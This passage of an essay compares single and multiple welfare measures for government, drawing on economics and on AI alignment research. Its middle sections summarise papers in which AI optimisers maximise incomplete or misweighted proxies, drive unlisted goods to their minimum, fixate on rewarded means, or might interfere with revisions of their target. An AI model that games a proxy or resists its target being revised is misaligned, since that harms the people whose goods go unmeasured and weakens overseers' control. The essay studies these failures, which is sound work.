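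To use the answers in a budget, economists multiply them by time. A wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, is one point on the 0 to 10 scale for one person for one year. A programme that raises the satisfaction of 200 people by half a point for three years produces 300 WELLBYs. If the programme costs £600,000, each WELLBY costs £2,000, and officials can compare that figure with the cost per WELLBY of a clinic or a bus route. The method assumes that a rise from 3 to 4 is worth as much as a rise from 8 to 9. To count extra years of life, someone must also decide which score is no better than being dead. In *A happy choice*, Frijters, Clark and colleagues go beyond cost comparisons and argue for making wellbeing the goal of government.

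Adding scores across years also assumes that a 7 means the same thing every year. One reason to doubt this is the economist Richard Easterlin's 1974 argument that raising everyone's income does not make everyone happier. One explanation is that people get used to what they have, and another is that they change how they use the scale. In a survey question that Hadley Cantril introduced in 1965, people place themselves on a ladder whose top is "the best possible life for you". Prati and Senik (2024), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, discuss the hypothesis that people's idea of the best possible life rises with living standards. If so, average satisfaction could be a poor way to compare a country with its own past, even if it is a good way to compare countries today.

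Prati and Senik (2026) try to correct for this in a paper of the same title by combining people's ratings of their current lives with their ratings of how life used to be, using archival American data. In Fleurbaey's summary, current ratings stay flat over the years, but people consistently judge that their situation has improved. After the correction, Prati and Senik find that Americans' well-being rose substantially from the 1950s to the early 2000s, on a par with GDP, health and education.

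The correction relies on memory. Prati and Senik (2022) compared people's memories of their life satisfaction with their ratings at the time, using about 260,000 judgements from more than 60,000 people. If people recall the past as worse than they rated it at the time, the correction overstates the rise in happiness. *Some evidence that people aren't getting happier over time* proposes a test that does not need memory. If the scale has stretched, someone who reports a 4 today is better off than someone who reported a 4 decades ago, and should be less likely to take a drastic step such as quitting a job. The link between low scores and big decisions should then have weakened. As its title indicates, the paper reports some evidence against a rise in happiness. The question remains open, and an answer from one country may not hold in another.

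A government with a target for this score could therefore improve people's lives and find the score unchanged after twenty years. The scale also stops at 10, so people near the top have little room to report improvement. Officials under pressure to raise the average would have a motive to favour whatever raises it before the next survey.

### When the weights are wrong

A survey answer may also give the wrong weight to the things people care about. *Self-reported wellbeing indicators are a valuable complement to traditional economic indicators* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2019) defines well-being as what people would choose for themselves if they were fully informed and clear-headed. It describes an earlier study that compared such choices with happiness and life satisfaction. Respondents were given hypothetical options, such as a job with a higher income and one that left more time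 for sleep, and said which they would choose and which would make them happier. The answers often matched, but people were more likely to choose the higher income than to expect it to make them happier or more satisfied.

The second study used real choices. The researchers surveyed 561 students from 23 American medical schools shortly after the students had ranked the hospital training programmes they wanted to enter. They used the rankings to estimate how much of one feature, such as prestige, students would give up for another. They then repeated the calculation using the students' predictions of their own happiness or life satisfaction instead of the rankings. The two sets of trade-offs typically differed by 60 per cent or more.

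How much this counts against life satisfaction as a measure depends on what well-being is. Someone who thinks well-being is being satisfied with one's life could reply that the students weighed their options wrongly, or that they were choosing partly for their families. Benjamin and colleagues can answer that the students made these decisions carefully and with high stakes, which is about as close to informed choice as a survey is likely to get.

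Miles Kimball, one of the paper's four authors, later published a passage on Goodhart's law that was left out of the final version. According to Kimball's *National Well-Being Indexes and Goodhart's Law*, a survey measure with the wrong relative weights may be a good proxy until a government adopts it as a target. If life satisfaction gives too little weight to the future, for example, the government may spend too little on education. This can happen without any cheating, because a well-intentioned government with a limited budget will look for whatever raises satisfaction most per pound, and so will favour what the measure overvalues.

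Suppose people care equally about material security and companionship, and a government has 100 to spend on them. If it spends a on security and b on companionship, well-being is ln a + ln b, so the best split is 50 and 50. Now suppose the survey gives security only 40 per cent of its proper weight, so the score is 0.4 ln a + ln b. In decades when both goods grew together, the score and well-being would have risen together, and nobody would have noticed the error. But a government that maximises the score will spend about 29 on security and 71 on companionship. The score goes up, but people are as badly off as if the government had thrown away nearly a tenth of the budget and split the rest evenly. The loss is this small only because returns to spending on each good diminish. If they did not, the government would spend everything on companionship.

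On this account the harm comes from the ratio between the weights, so Benjamin and colleagues want to correct it. They favour asking people about many aspects of life, including health, sense of purpose and ability to support a family, along with happiness and satisfaction. They would also ask people to choose between improvements in different aspects. These choices show how people trade one aspect against another at the margin, and the trade-offs provide the weights for each person's index, much as prices provide the weights in a measure of consumption. Giving up aggregation would not solve the problem as they describe it. Officials would still favour some goods over others when they spent money, and their implicit weights might be further from the public's than the survey's weights. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that their own list of possible aspects grew to more than 2,000, and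 that differences in how people use response scales would still be a problem for an index. For now they recommend survey measures as a complement to economic statistics.

The remedy is less reliable under heavy optimisation. Benjamin and colleagues present the index as an approximation that is valid for small changes, because its weights are based on people's current circumstances. In the example above, people who have 50 of each good value a little more of either equally, so the correct index at that point is a + b. If companionship then becomes 5 per cent cheaper to provide, a government that maximises the index will spend its whole budget on companionship and none on security, even though the weights were exactly right when researchers measured them. To prevent this, researchers would have to keep measuring the weights as spending shifted, and more often the harder the government optimised.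 An index with fixed weights also fails Kimball's test for a single question, which is that the measure must have no way to go up while overall well-being goes down.

### Holding officials to account

However good the weights are, someone has to judge whether officials have done their job. In *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2002, online 2015), the economist Michael Jensen argues that judging company managers requires a single objective. He was arguing against stakeholder theory, which asks managers to serve workers, customers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. In Jensen's view, a manager with many objectives effectively has none, because he can defend any result by pointing to a group it served. If he raises wages and profits fall, for example, he can say he served the workers. The board can therefore never show that he has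 failed. Jensen still wants managers to look after all these groups, but he would settle conflicts between them by choosing what most increases the long-run value of the firm.

The argument also applies to a minister with a dashboard of separate measures. But much of its force comes from fixing the standard before the results arrive, which can be done without a single measure. A mine manager who has promised that nobody will die underground cannot defend three deaths by pointing to higher output, even though the promise involves no overall score. A single measure also settles cases in which no promise has been broken and some things have improved while others have got worse.

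Freeman, Wicks and Parmar (2004) reverse the accountability argument in *Stakeholder Theory and "The Corporate Objective Revisited"*, a reply to Anant Sundaram and Andrew Inkpen, who had made a case much like Jensen's. Freeman and colleagues argue that a manager whose main duty is to make money for shareholders will find it easier to excuse practices that harm workers or suppliers, to whom he supposedly owes nothing. They also think the world is too complicated for a manager to know how a new plant in Indonesia will affect operations in Paris, let alone Friday's share price.

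Freeman and colleagues cite the scandals at Enron, WorldCom and HealthSouth, but concede that the shareholder view condemns what happened there. Enron's shareholders also lost heavily, so the failure seems to have come from pursuing the current share price as a proxy for the firm's long-run value, rather than from pursuing long-run value itself. This doesn't refute Jensen's goal of maximising long-run value, but a board cannot observe that value and has to judge managers by something it can observe. Freeman and colleagues also describe the interests of the different groups as fundamentally joint, which weakens their objection to a single measure, because one measure would serve all the groups if their interests always moved together. Sundaram and Inkpen (2004) replied that their critics had no empirically supportable alternative. Neither side tested whether managers with one objective neglect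 other people more than managers with several do.

Jensen's argument is weaker for governments than for firms. Sundaram and Inkpen argue that workers and suppliers have contracts and courts to protect them when a company puts its shareholders first. A government that maximises a welfare measure also writes the laws, so the people and goods that its measure neglects may have no comparable protection.

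### A narrower measure

Fleurbaey and Benjamin's group want the single number to cover more of life, but Ross, in *In defense of standard welfare measurement*, argues against Sen's case for adding other indicators to income and consumption in development policy. Ross holds that Sen's theoretical and practical reasons for a broader set do not support each other in the way Sen suggests, and uses a case from rural South Africa to show practical problems with Sen's approach. Ross concludes that development indicators should become narrower, with special attention to women's incomes.

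Unlike Fleurbaey's, this defence does not require income to summarise everything that matters. Women's income could be a useful indicator if it is correlated with many things that are hard to record, such as whether a woman can leave a violent husband or keep her daughters in school. It also captures something household income misses, because a family can become richer while the women in it control no more money than before.

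People who accept Sen's account of well-being can still accept the proposal. *Inequality, disadvantage and the capability approach* argues that the approach is a theory of what matters and leaves open what to measure. A capability theorist can use data on resources if they are a better proxy for capabilities than the available direct measures. Sen's example of the undernourished man with the higher income shows that income can mislead about a particular person, but a survey of capabilities with badly designed questions could mislead about more people.

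Ross's measure would have some advantages as a target. Auditors can check a payment to a woman's account more easily than a claim about her opportunities, and a government that wants to raise women's incomes can simply pay them. But the target could push women from unpaid care into long hours of badly paid work, and the whole wage would count as a gain. Where couples farm together, officials could raise the figure by recording crop sales in the wife's name, even if her husband kept the money.

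## The case that what is left out matters more than how many scales are used

If a target for women's incomes draws women out of unpaid care, it does harm because nobody counts the care. Neither reporting income separately nor using a better formula to combine it with health would prevent this. Several economists and computer scientists have built mathematical models of targets that leave something out. Their results suggest that what the measures cover often matters more than whether they use one scale or several, though good coverage is not enough by itself.

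### Effort moves to what the employer can measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills in the test and neglect creative thinking and spoken and written communication. The opponents preferred a fixed salary. The usual economic model of incentives included only one task, so it could not represent their objection.

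In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides her effort between several tasks. Her employer benefits from all of them but can measure only some, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for each unit of measured performance. For a teacher whose employer can measure tested skills but not untested ones, the best bonus per unit is

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

where B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on tested and untested skills. The C terms are second derivatives of the teacher's cost of effort. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much effort she takes away from untested skills for each extra unit she puts into tested ones. In the denominator, r is her aversion to risk and σ² is the noise in the test, so with a perfectly accurate test the denominator is 1.

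Suppose the test is accurate, effort on tested skills is worth 10 a unit, and each extra unit takes half a unit of effort away from untested skills. If effort on untested skills is worth nothing, the best bonus is 10. It falls to 5 if that effort is also worth 10 a unit, and to zero if it is worth 20. If it is worth more, the employer should penalise good test results. The best bonus depends on the value of the skills the test leaves out, and a more accurate test would not change this.

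The model gives a starker result for home repairs. A homeowner can easily check whether a contractor finishes on time, but not whether he is careful or gives good advice. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the contractor will work a certain number of hours for a fixed fee, that he does not mind how he divides them, and that a job done without any care is worthless. With only a fixed fee, he divides his time as the homeowner wishes, but any bonus for punctuality, however small, leads him to spend all his time on finishing punctually, which makes the job worthless. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk. A contractor who took some pride in his work would respond less drastically to a small bonus, but he would still shift time from care to punctuality.

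Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe ways to protect an unmeasured task without measuring it. An employer can restrict whatever competes with it, such as by forbidding private business during working hours. She can also give the easily measured tasks to one person with strong incentives and the rest to another with weak ones. This too keeps goods separate, but by assigning them to different people rather than putting them on different scales. A government could do the same with a vaccination agency and a mental health service. The two would still compete for money, though, so whoever divides the budget would face the original problem.

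Ownership is another protection. The owner of a fast-food franchise pays royalties of at most 10 per cent of sales and keeps the rest, while the manager of an identical restaurant owned by the company typically gets no bonus for sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute this difference to the risk that a manager with a large sales bonus might let the business run down. A franchisee who did that would lose the value of something he owns, so nobody needs to measure how well he looks after it. Governments have no close equivalent because an official cannot own the health of a population.

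### Goods that a target omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, replace the worker with a machine that only maximises its target. In their model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes, s = (s₁, …, s_L), and a person's welfare U(s) rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so the attributes must satisfy C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with each attribute. Each attribute i has a minimum, bᵢ. The person cannot specify everything she values, so she gives the machine a proxy that depends on only J < L of the attributes. The machine then keeps changing the world to raise the proxy. It doesn't cheat, and it measures the J attributes without error.

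According to their Theorem 1, if this process settles at some state s*, then every attribute k that the proxy omits is at its minimum there (s*ₖ = bₖ). This is because, if an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, so it would not have settled there.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state the theorem for a proxy that is a single number, but the reasoning also applies to a dashboard. Keeping the listed goods separate does not protect the goods left off the list. Suppose a government has no formula for combining its indicators and accepts any change that raises one of them and lowers none. As long as an omitted good is above its minimum, the government can reduce it and use the freed resources to raise one of the indicators. No indicator falls, so the government approves each such step until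 the omitted good reaches its minimum. Sen's partial ordering, applied to an incomplete list, would rank each of these steps as an improvement.

Losing an omitted good may not be a disaster, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that it "may not even be suboptimal". A welfare index that leaves out public fountains might cost a city its fountains, which is a small price for better hospitals. Their Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which the loss outweighs any gain. Name any level of welfare u, however low. If the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough, maximising the proxy eventually brings welfare down to u or below. This holds for every u, and for every proxy that leaves something out, if and only if the set

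{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

is compact for every u. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.

Diminishing returns are the main reason to expect this. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as (∂U/∂sᵢ)/(∂C/∂sᵢ), which is roughly the welfare gained by putting one more unit of resources into that attribute. The set is compact if each attribute's sensitivity never rises and tends to zero as the attribute grows, U and C are sums of separate terms for each attribute, and the resources needed to increase an attribute by one unit never approach zero. Under these conditions the machine keeps increasing some goods even when more of them adds almost no welfare, and it takes the resources from goods whose loss does people more and more harm.

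A measure that is hard to game can still be a bad thing to maximise, because whatever it leaves out may be neglected. The infant death rate is hard to fake, but a government that cared about nothing else would take money from pensions, policing and universities for as long as doing so could save one more infant.

### Coverage, weights and floors

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorems with a platform that recommends content. Its designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Welfare is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100, so each extra unit of an attribute uses up more of that limit than the last. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. As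 the platform optimises this proxy, welfare rises at first, then levels off and falls. The same eventually happens if the proxy contains any other pair of attributes.

The paper plots these paths but doesn't list their end points, which can be calculated from its formulas with simple arithmetic. The totals below add the assumption, which is not in the paper, that no attribute can fall below zero.

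| What the platform maximises | Final levels | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| One attribute | 10, 0, 0, 0 | 10 |
| Two, with equal weights | 7.1, 7.1, 0, 0 | 14.1 |
| Three, with equal weights | 5.8, 5.8, 5.8, 0 | 17.3 |
| Four, with equal weights | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 |
| Four, with weights 4, 1, 1, 1 | 9.2, 2.3, 2.3, 2.3 | 16.1 |
| One, with floors of 3 on the others | 8.5, 3, 3, 3 | 17.5 |

The first four rows all use a single number as the target, and welfare doubles as its coverage improves. This is the clearest support for the view that omissions matter more than the number of scales. But the fifth row counts against any simple version of that view, because a target that covers all four attributes with bad weights does worse than one that omits an attribute and weights the other three correctly.

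The result in the last row is better than either of these, although the platform maximises only one attribute. Floors limit the damage from a narrow target, even without accurate weights. A designer who lacks broad coverage, accurate weights or floors can therefore partly make up for it with one of the others.

Floors still need some coverage, because someone has to measure each protected good at least well enough to notice when it falls too low. If the platform had floors of 3 on only two of the other attributes, the remaining one would drop to zero and welfare would be 15.1. The height of the floors matters too. With floors of 1 on all three, welfare would be only 12.8, and with floors of 5 it would reach the full 20, but nobody could meet floors of 6 on all three. A designer who could set the floors at exactly 5 would already know the ideal outcome. (Whether a floor also puts an implicit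 price on the good it protects is a separate question.)

The harm an incomplete target does also depends on the starting point. If all four attributes start at 5, maximising two of them cuts welfare from 20 to 14.1. If they all start at 2, maximising the same two raises welfare from 8 to 14.1, because most of the available resources were idle. This may partly explain why economic output has been a more reasonable stand-in for welfare in countries with much unused capacity.

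Bad weights can do as much damage as leaving something out. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a restaurant run by an artificial agent trained to pursue both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, with accurate data on each. With a fixed budget, it can buy cheap ingredients for many meals or expensive ones for fewer. Every point on the curved edge of what the restaurant can achieve is the best one for some weighting of the two goals, including the point where the agent gives up customer satisfaction completely. The trainers may have expected a compromise, but an agent that has learnt the wrong weights can choose that point. Requiring a minimum level of satisfaction would rule it out, whatever weights the agent had learnt.

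### Freezing what the target omits, and revising the target

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies for an incomplete proxy. One is to hold the omitted attributes at their present levels while the machine optimises the others. Suppose the platform's four attributes all stand at 3, so that welfare, their sum, is 12. If the platform maximises revenue and engagement quality while diversity and community well-being stay at 3, the first two rise to 6.4 each and welfare rises to 18.8. If diversity and community well-being were not held at 3, welfare would end at 14.1. The remedy works because welfare can then change only through the attributes in the proxy. If the designers weight those correctly, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in welfare.

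It is hard to make a machine leave alone the many things that nobody has listed. Some researchers try to do this by penalising any large change to the world, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect it to remain hard to do reliably. In government, a general rule against side effects would also block many useful reforms, since almost every policy changes something that its target leaves out.

The other remedy is to revise the proxy regularly. This guarantees nothing with a wasteful machine, which might destroy a great deal of an omitted good for a tiny gain in the proxy before anyone could react. The only safe instruction for such a machine is to switch off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient machine, which reduces an omitted attribute only when this frees resources for the proxy. Under that assumption, a proxy made up of the J attributes with the highest sensitivities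 will improve welfare as long as the world stays close to its starting point. Once the world has moved too far, the person chooses a new set, so the machine must change the world slowly enough for her to respond.

Combining the two remedies gives a stronger result. If the person always pairs the most sensitive attribute with the least sensitive one, and the machine leaves the rest alone, welfare converges to its maximum. On the platform, the scarcest attribute is always the most sensitive. Suppose the four attributes are at 7, 5, 5 and 1, which uses up all the resources and gives a total welfare of 18. Optimising a proxy that covers only the first and the last would bring both to 5 and raise welfare to 20. So a target that covers at most two goods at a time can do as well as one that covers all four.

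This weakens the case for long lists, but someone still has to keep track of every good. The person who revises the target must know how each good is doing and how much she cares about it, so she must have the knowledge that the proxy lacks. She must also be free to act on it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the machine must not interfere with revisions. Officials whose careers depend on the current target could interfere quite easily, for example by arguing that a change would make the figures impossible to compare with last year's.

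Trying to list everything that matters may also be hopeless when the optimiser is powerful enough. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study agents with a fixed objective that scores only outcomes, whether the designer wrote it by hand or a neural network learnt it from human choices. They give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless the objective contains an impractically large amount of information, measured in bits, about what the designer really wants.

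Under these conditions, most possible outcomes are nearly worthless compared with the present one. An untrained robot is harmless because it falls over and lies on the floor, but an extremely capable robot with an arbitrary goal is dangerous because it can rearrange the world to suit that goal. No ministry has that much power, so the result matters more for advanced machines than for governments. Marklund and colleagues also find that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes. This fits well with Holmstrom and Milgrom's conclusion that weak incentives can be best when part of the job goes unmeasured.

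### When several proxies are better than one

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the machine measures perfectly whatever it measures at all. Real indicators contain errors, and several of them together can be more accurate than one. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, which showed how much depends on rare, enormous errors, also has a short discussion of this. Suppose that each of n measures equals the goal plus an error of its own, and that the errors are independent and equally variable. The typical error of the average is then smaller than that of a single measure by a factor of √n, so four measures halve it. (The formula in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* has 1/√n where averaging gives 1/n, which looks like a slip, since it would cancel the benefit.)

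The improvement is small compared with what strong optimisation requires. When errors have thick tails, the paper suggests, a measure whose correlation with the goal is ρ can be counterproductive for picking out a top fraction smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1). With a correlation of 0.9, that fraction is nearly half. A ministry could use such a measure to identify the better half of its schools, but should not use it to find the best 1 per cent. Averaging four such measures with independent errors would lower the fraction to about a quarter, and by the same rule the ministry would need more than 2,000 of them to lower it to 1 per cent.

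Averaging also leaves any shared error in place. Suppose each measure's error is the sum of a common part and a separate part, each with a variance of 1. A single measure then has an error variance of 2. Averaging four measures reduces this to 1.25, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 1.01, but no number of measures can bring it below 1 because the common part remains.

Thomas and Uminsky describe a case that shows where shared errors come from. Researchers searched medical records for factors that predict a stroke, and the best predictors included accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies, none of which causes strokes. A stroke enters the records only if the patient sees a doctor, gets the right tests and receives the diagnosis, so the model was largely identifying people who use a lot of health care. A health ministry that averaged twenty indicators from the same records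 would still know very little about people who never see a doctor.

Shared error is closely related to omission. If a ministry treats literacy, life expectancy and income as three proxies for overall welfare, the error in each includes everything it leaves out. Literacy leaves out health, but life expectancy makes up for that. None of the three includes loneliness, so their average doesn't either. A fourth indicator helps most if it covers something the other three all miss, and hardly at all if it is another measure of schooling.

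A very large error in one measure can also distort an average of several, because the average's error has a tail as thick as that of the worst measure. Suppose that one of five measures has an error that exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for any x above 1. Averaging divides that error by five, so its contribution exceeds x with probability 1/(125x³). This is much less likely, but the probability falls at the same slow rate as x grows, so someone who searches hard enough for a high average will still find cases where that one measure is badly wrong.

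Statisticians have ways of combining measures that are more robust than averaging. If five inspectors score a school at 5, 5, 6, 6 and 500, the average is 104.4 but the median is 6. The median works here because all five inspectors are trying to measure the same thing. It would be a poor way to combine different goods, since a country with four good scores and a disastrous one for health would still have a good median. Methods that protect a measure from error can therefore hide the losses that Sen wanted to keep visible.

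El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that an evaluator could also pick one measure at random, which avoids computing them all. But someone who maximises the expected score is then in effect maximising the average of the measures, so any errors they share would remain.

In a simulation in the same paper, an algorithm recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever he has already seen. The measure of his satisfaction is right about his original tastes but underestimates the drift. El-Mhamdi and Hoang drew 100,000 versions of the algorithm at random and found a correlation of 0.8 between the measure and his true satisfaction. But the version with the best measured score, 61,099, had a true score of only 986, while the best true score available was 56,539. They present this as an illustration, not evidence about real platforms. Still, adding measures would not have helped if they had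 all underestimated the drift.

Most of these results assume that a measure's error has nothing to do with the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed around zero, with variances a and b and a covariance of c, then among cases where the measure exceeds a high threshold m, the expected value of the goal is approximately

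m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

If a is 4 and b is 1, this is 0.8m when the goal and the error are unrelated and about 0.71m when c is 1. As long as the goal varies more than the error, raising the measure still raises the goal, even though the correlation between the two falls to zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign form of Goodhart's law.

The formula gives a much worse answer if the error varies more than the goal and moves strongly against it. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the goal falls by a quarter of a unit for every unit the measure rises. Faked statistics could easily follow this pattern, because the officials with the worst results have the most reason to inflate them. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case in which thick-tailed errors tend to be largest where the goal is close to zero, and maximising the measure then drives the goal to its minimum. They leave combining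 several measures to future work. The mathematical case for averaging is therefore still only a remark about independent errors, which officials under the same pressure are unlikely to make.

### Counting a means as an end

Adding an indicator can also do harm. Sen objected to income as a measure of advantage because it is only a means to other things. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how much harm confusing means with ends can do once an agent optimises. Its example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. It sometimes gets the chance to move to an intermediate state, where each step has a reward of -1 but from which it can reach the goal. The goal has a large reward, M, and afterwards the agent returns to the common state and waits for another chance.

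Suppose the wait lasts 98 steps on average, so that a full cycle takes 100, and M is 101. An agent that always moves on earns 100 per cycle, or 1 per step. Suppose the designers get the reward for the goal exactly right but also assign a reward of about 5 to the intermediate state, because good things usually follow from it. By their measure, an agent that stays in the intermediate state earns 5 per step, and one that moves on earns about 1.06. The agent therefore stays there for ever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible average.

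Marklund and colleagues describe the mistake as mixing a state's reward, r, with its value, V, which accounts for the rewards the agent can expect later. Up to a change of scale, the faulty measure is (1 − β)r + βV. They prove that however small β is, the agent ends up with −1 per step if M is large enough and the wait is long enough. This happens because the agent can reach the rewarding state only rarely and can stay as long as it likes in a state that is unpleasant but promising. The theorem covers only this example, though they expect the problem to arise in more complicated settings that share these two features.

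Employment policy may be a case where rewarding a means draws effort away from the goal. A ministry with targets for both jobs and enrolment in training might score best by keeping people in training, since it can fill a course every month but cannot find everyone a good job. The faulty measure in the example omits nothing of value and rewards the goal correctly. Its only defect is that it also rewards a means. Better coverage therefore requires including more of what matters for its own sake, which a longer list may not do. Government dashboards contain many such means, including school places, clinics and electricity connections. Where officials have to track a means, a floor is probably safer than a reward, because they gain nothing by exceeding it.

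A measure can also end up counting means as well as ends when researchers take its weights from people's choices. In Marklund and colleagues' example, an assistant sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, and her choice doesn't show which. They show that a common method of learning goals from such choices can wrongly classify what people expect to be useful as what they enjoy. The same ambiguity affects the surveys that Benjamin and colleagues would use to weight their well-being index. Someone who chooses more income over more sleep may want the money for her children's schooling, and an index that also includes schooling would then count the schooling twice.

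### A slate of metrics

Thomas and Uminsky advise organisations and algorithm designers to use what they call a slate of metrics. Their main example comes from a management article by Andrew Likierman, which is also the source of their claim about gaming. The law firm Clifford Chance had based bonuses on the hours its lawyers billed, but replaced this with seven criteria: respect and mentoring, quality of work, service to clients, integrity, contribution to the community, commitment to diversity, and contribution to the firm. Likierman's other example is the telecommunications company SoftBank, which measured performance over three time horizons.

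Both examples change several things at once. Clifford Chance went from one measure to seven, but it also began to count things that billable hours had left out, and most of the new criteria need a colleague's judgement rather than a timesheet. Any of these changes might discourage gaming. The firm also still had to combine the seven assessments into one bonus for each lawyer. If the change worked, the reason could just as easily be better coverage as separate measurement.

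Thomas and Uminsky's advice on diversity in technology companies is more about coverage than gaming. The share of new employees from under-represented groups is a very limited measure by itself, because a company could recruit many such people and drive them away within a year. Thomas and Uminsky would therefore also look at promotion, retention, share ownership and the number of harassment victims who have had to sign confidentiality agreements, all of which the recruitment figure omits. They would not combine these figures into a single score, but nothing in their example shows that a score including all of them would do worse.

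The rest of the proposal addresses omissions that no list of metrics can repair. Thomas and Uminsky want organisations to combine metrics with qualitative accounts, such as interviews with employees, and to involve the people a decision will affect most. They cite the data scientist Chris Wiggins, who argues that nobody can know in advance everything users will experience, or therefore which metrics would capture it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy assumes that someone can tell what the current target is missing, and this proposal provides such people. Patients who wait in a corridor know about the problem before any ministry has an indicator for it, but officials who are doing well on the existing indicators have little reason to ask them.

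## Whether every choice between goods implies a rate of exchange

Even a government with a complete list of goods and accurate figures for each has a limited budget. Suppose it can either hire nurses who will save one more life or spend the same money on teachers who will teach 200 more children to read. If it hires the nurses, it has in effect judged that one life is worth at least as much as the literacy of 200 children. If it would have hired the teachers had they been able to teach 300 children, its rate of exchange is somewhere between 200 and 300 readers per life. The ministers may never have written down such a figure, and may find the idea offensive, but anyone can work it out from their choices. On this view, a government that measures goods separately still weighs them on a common scale, even if it doesn't state one.

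In Fleurbaey's version of the argument, mutually consistent decisions "reflect a ranking among the dimensions of the dashboard", and a numerical objective can represent that ranking. If this settled the matter, officials would be maximising a single number either way, and it would make little sense to ask whether separate measures hold up better than a single one.

### What past regulations imply about the value of a life

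Economists have applied the argument most often to spending that prevents deaths. They use the value of a statistical life, which is the total people would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. If each of 1,000 people would pay $5,000 to avoid a one-in-1,000 risk of dying, the value is $5 million. Viscusi and Aldy (2003), in *The Value of Statistical Life*, trace this approach to Thomas Schelling's 1968 discussion of life-saving, and hold that all policy choices about risk ultimately balance further reductions against further costs. According to *Federal Agency Valuations of Human Life* (1988), a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, agencies that avoid the calculation still reveal a value, which an outsider can infer from the cost of a rule and the number of lives it would save.

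Morrall made this calculation for 44 federal health and safety rules in *A Review of the Record* (1986). A workplace limit on arsenic cost nearly 1,000 times as much per life saved as a requirement for car steering columns that collapse in a crash. Going by the medians in his sample, the government would save about 2,000 lives by spending a billion dollars on safety rules and 27 by spending it on cancer rules.

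An agency that adopts a rule shows only that it values a life at no less than the rule's cost per life saved, just as someone who buys a loaf of bread for £1 might have been willing to pay £5. These figures therefore don't establish that the agencies valued a life very differently. In Morrall's ranking, all 26 adopted rules cost less per life saved than any of the eight rejected ones, which is what a single, very high limit on that cost would produce. The agencies were inconsistent only if they also passed up cheaper ways to save lives, and Morrall assumes that such opportunities existed.

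His figures are also averages, whereas a marginal rate of exchange depends on the cost of saving the last life. A proposed rule on grain dust would save most lives at large export elevators, but most of its cost would fall on small country ones. Extending the rule to the small elevators would therefore cost far more per life saved than the average.

Morrall's figures also depend on his adjustments to the agencies' estimates. He discounted future lives at 10 per cent a year, so a death prevented 30 years from now counts as about a seventeenth of a death prevented today. This makes rules against slow diseases such as cancer look very expensive. According to *Regulatory Costs of Mythic Proportions*, a critique of his work, without these adjustments the cost per life falls below $5 million for all but two of the rules. An agency that did not discount lives never accepted the rate of exchange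 that his table implies.

Van Houtven and Cropper (1996), in *When is a Life Too Costly to Save*, got closer to the margin by comparing what the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned with what it left alone. In 1985 the agency announced that it intended to ban asbestos in 39 products, and it later estimated both the cost of a ban and the cancer cases avoided for 31 of them. Van Houtven and Cropper assume that the agency tends to ban a product when

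aM − bC > 0

where M is the number of cancer cases avoided and C is the cost in millions of dollars. The ratio a/b is then the value that the decisions place on avoiding one case. Their estimates are 4.85 for a and 0.099 for b, which gives about $49 million in 1989 prices, roughly ten times what workers' pay for risky jobs suggested at the time. The model predicts 87 per cent of the decisions correctly. Among its failures, the agency banned asbestos in transmission parts at $500 million per case but allowed it in packing, where a ban would have cost $43 million per case.

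The same method gives strange results for pesticides. The agency's decisions imply a value of about $52 million for avoiding a cancer case among people who apply pesticides, and less than $100,000 for one among people who eat the treated food. Regulators may have cared 500 times as much about the workers, but Van Houtven and Cropper suggest that they may not have believed the estimates for consumers. One estimate was 200 cancer cases a year from macadamia nuts sprayed with a single fungicide, based on the assumption that the residue stays at the legal maximum until someone eats the nut. An implied value depends on what the analyst thinks each option would achieve, so it doesn't show how officials valued avoiding a cancer case if they expected different results.

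### Why a set of weights fits every efficient choice

The general argument is geometrical. Let h and e be a country's scores for health and education, and suppose the government can achieve any combination for which h² + e² is at most 100. The combinations for which h² + e² equals 100 form the frontier. They are efficient because the government cannot raise one score without lowering the other. The set of achievable combinations is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of them stays within the set.

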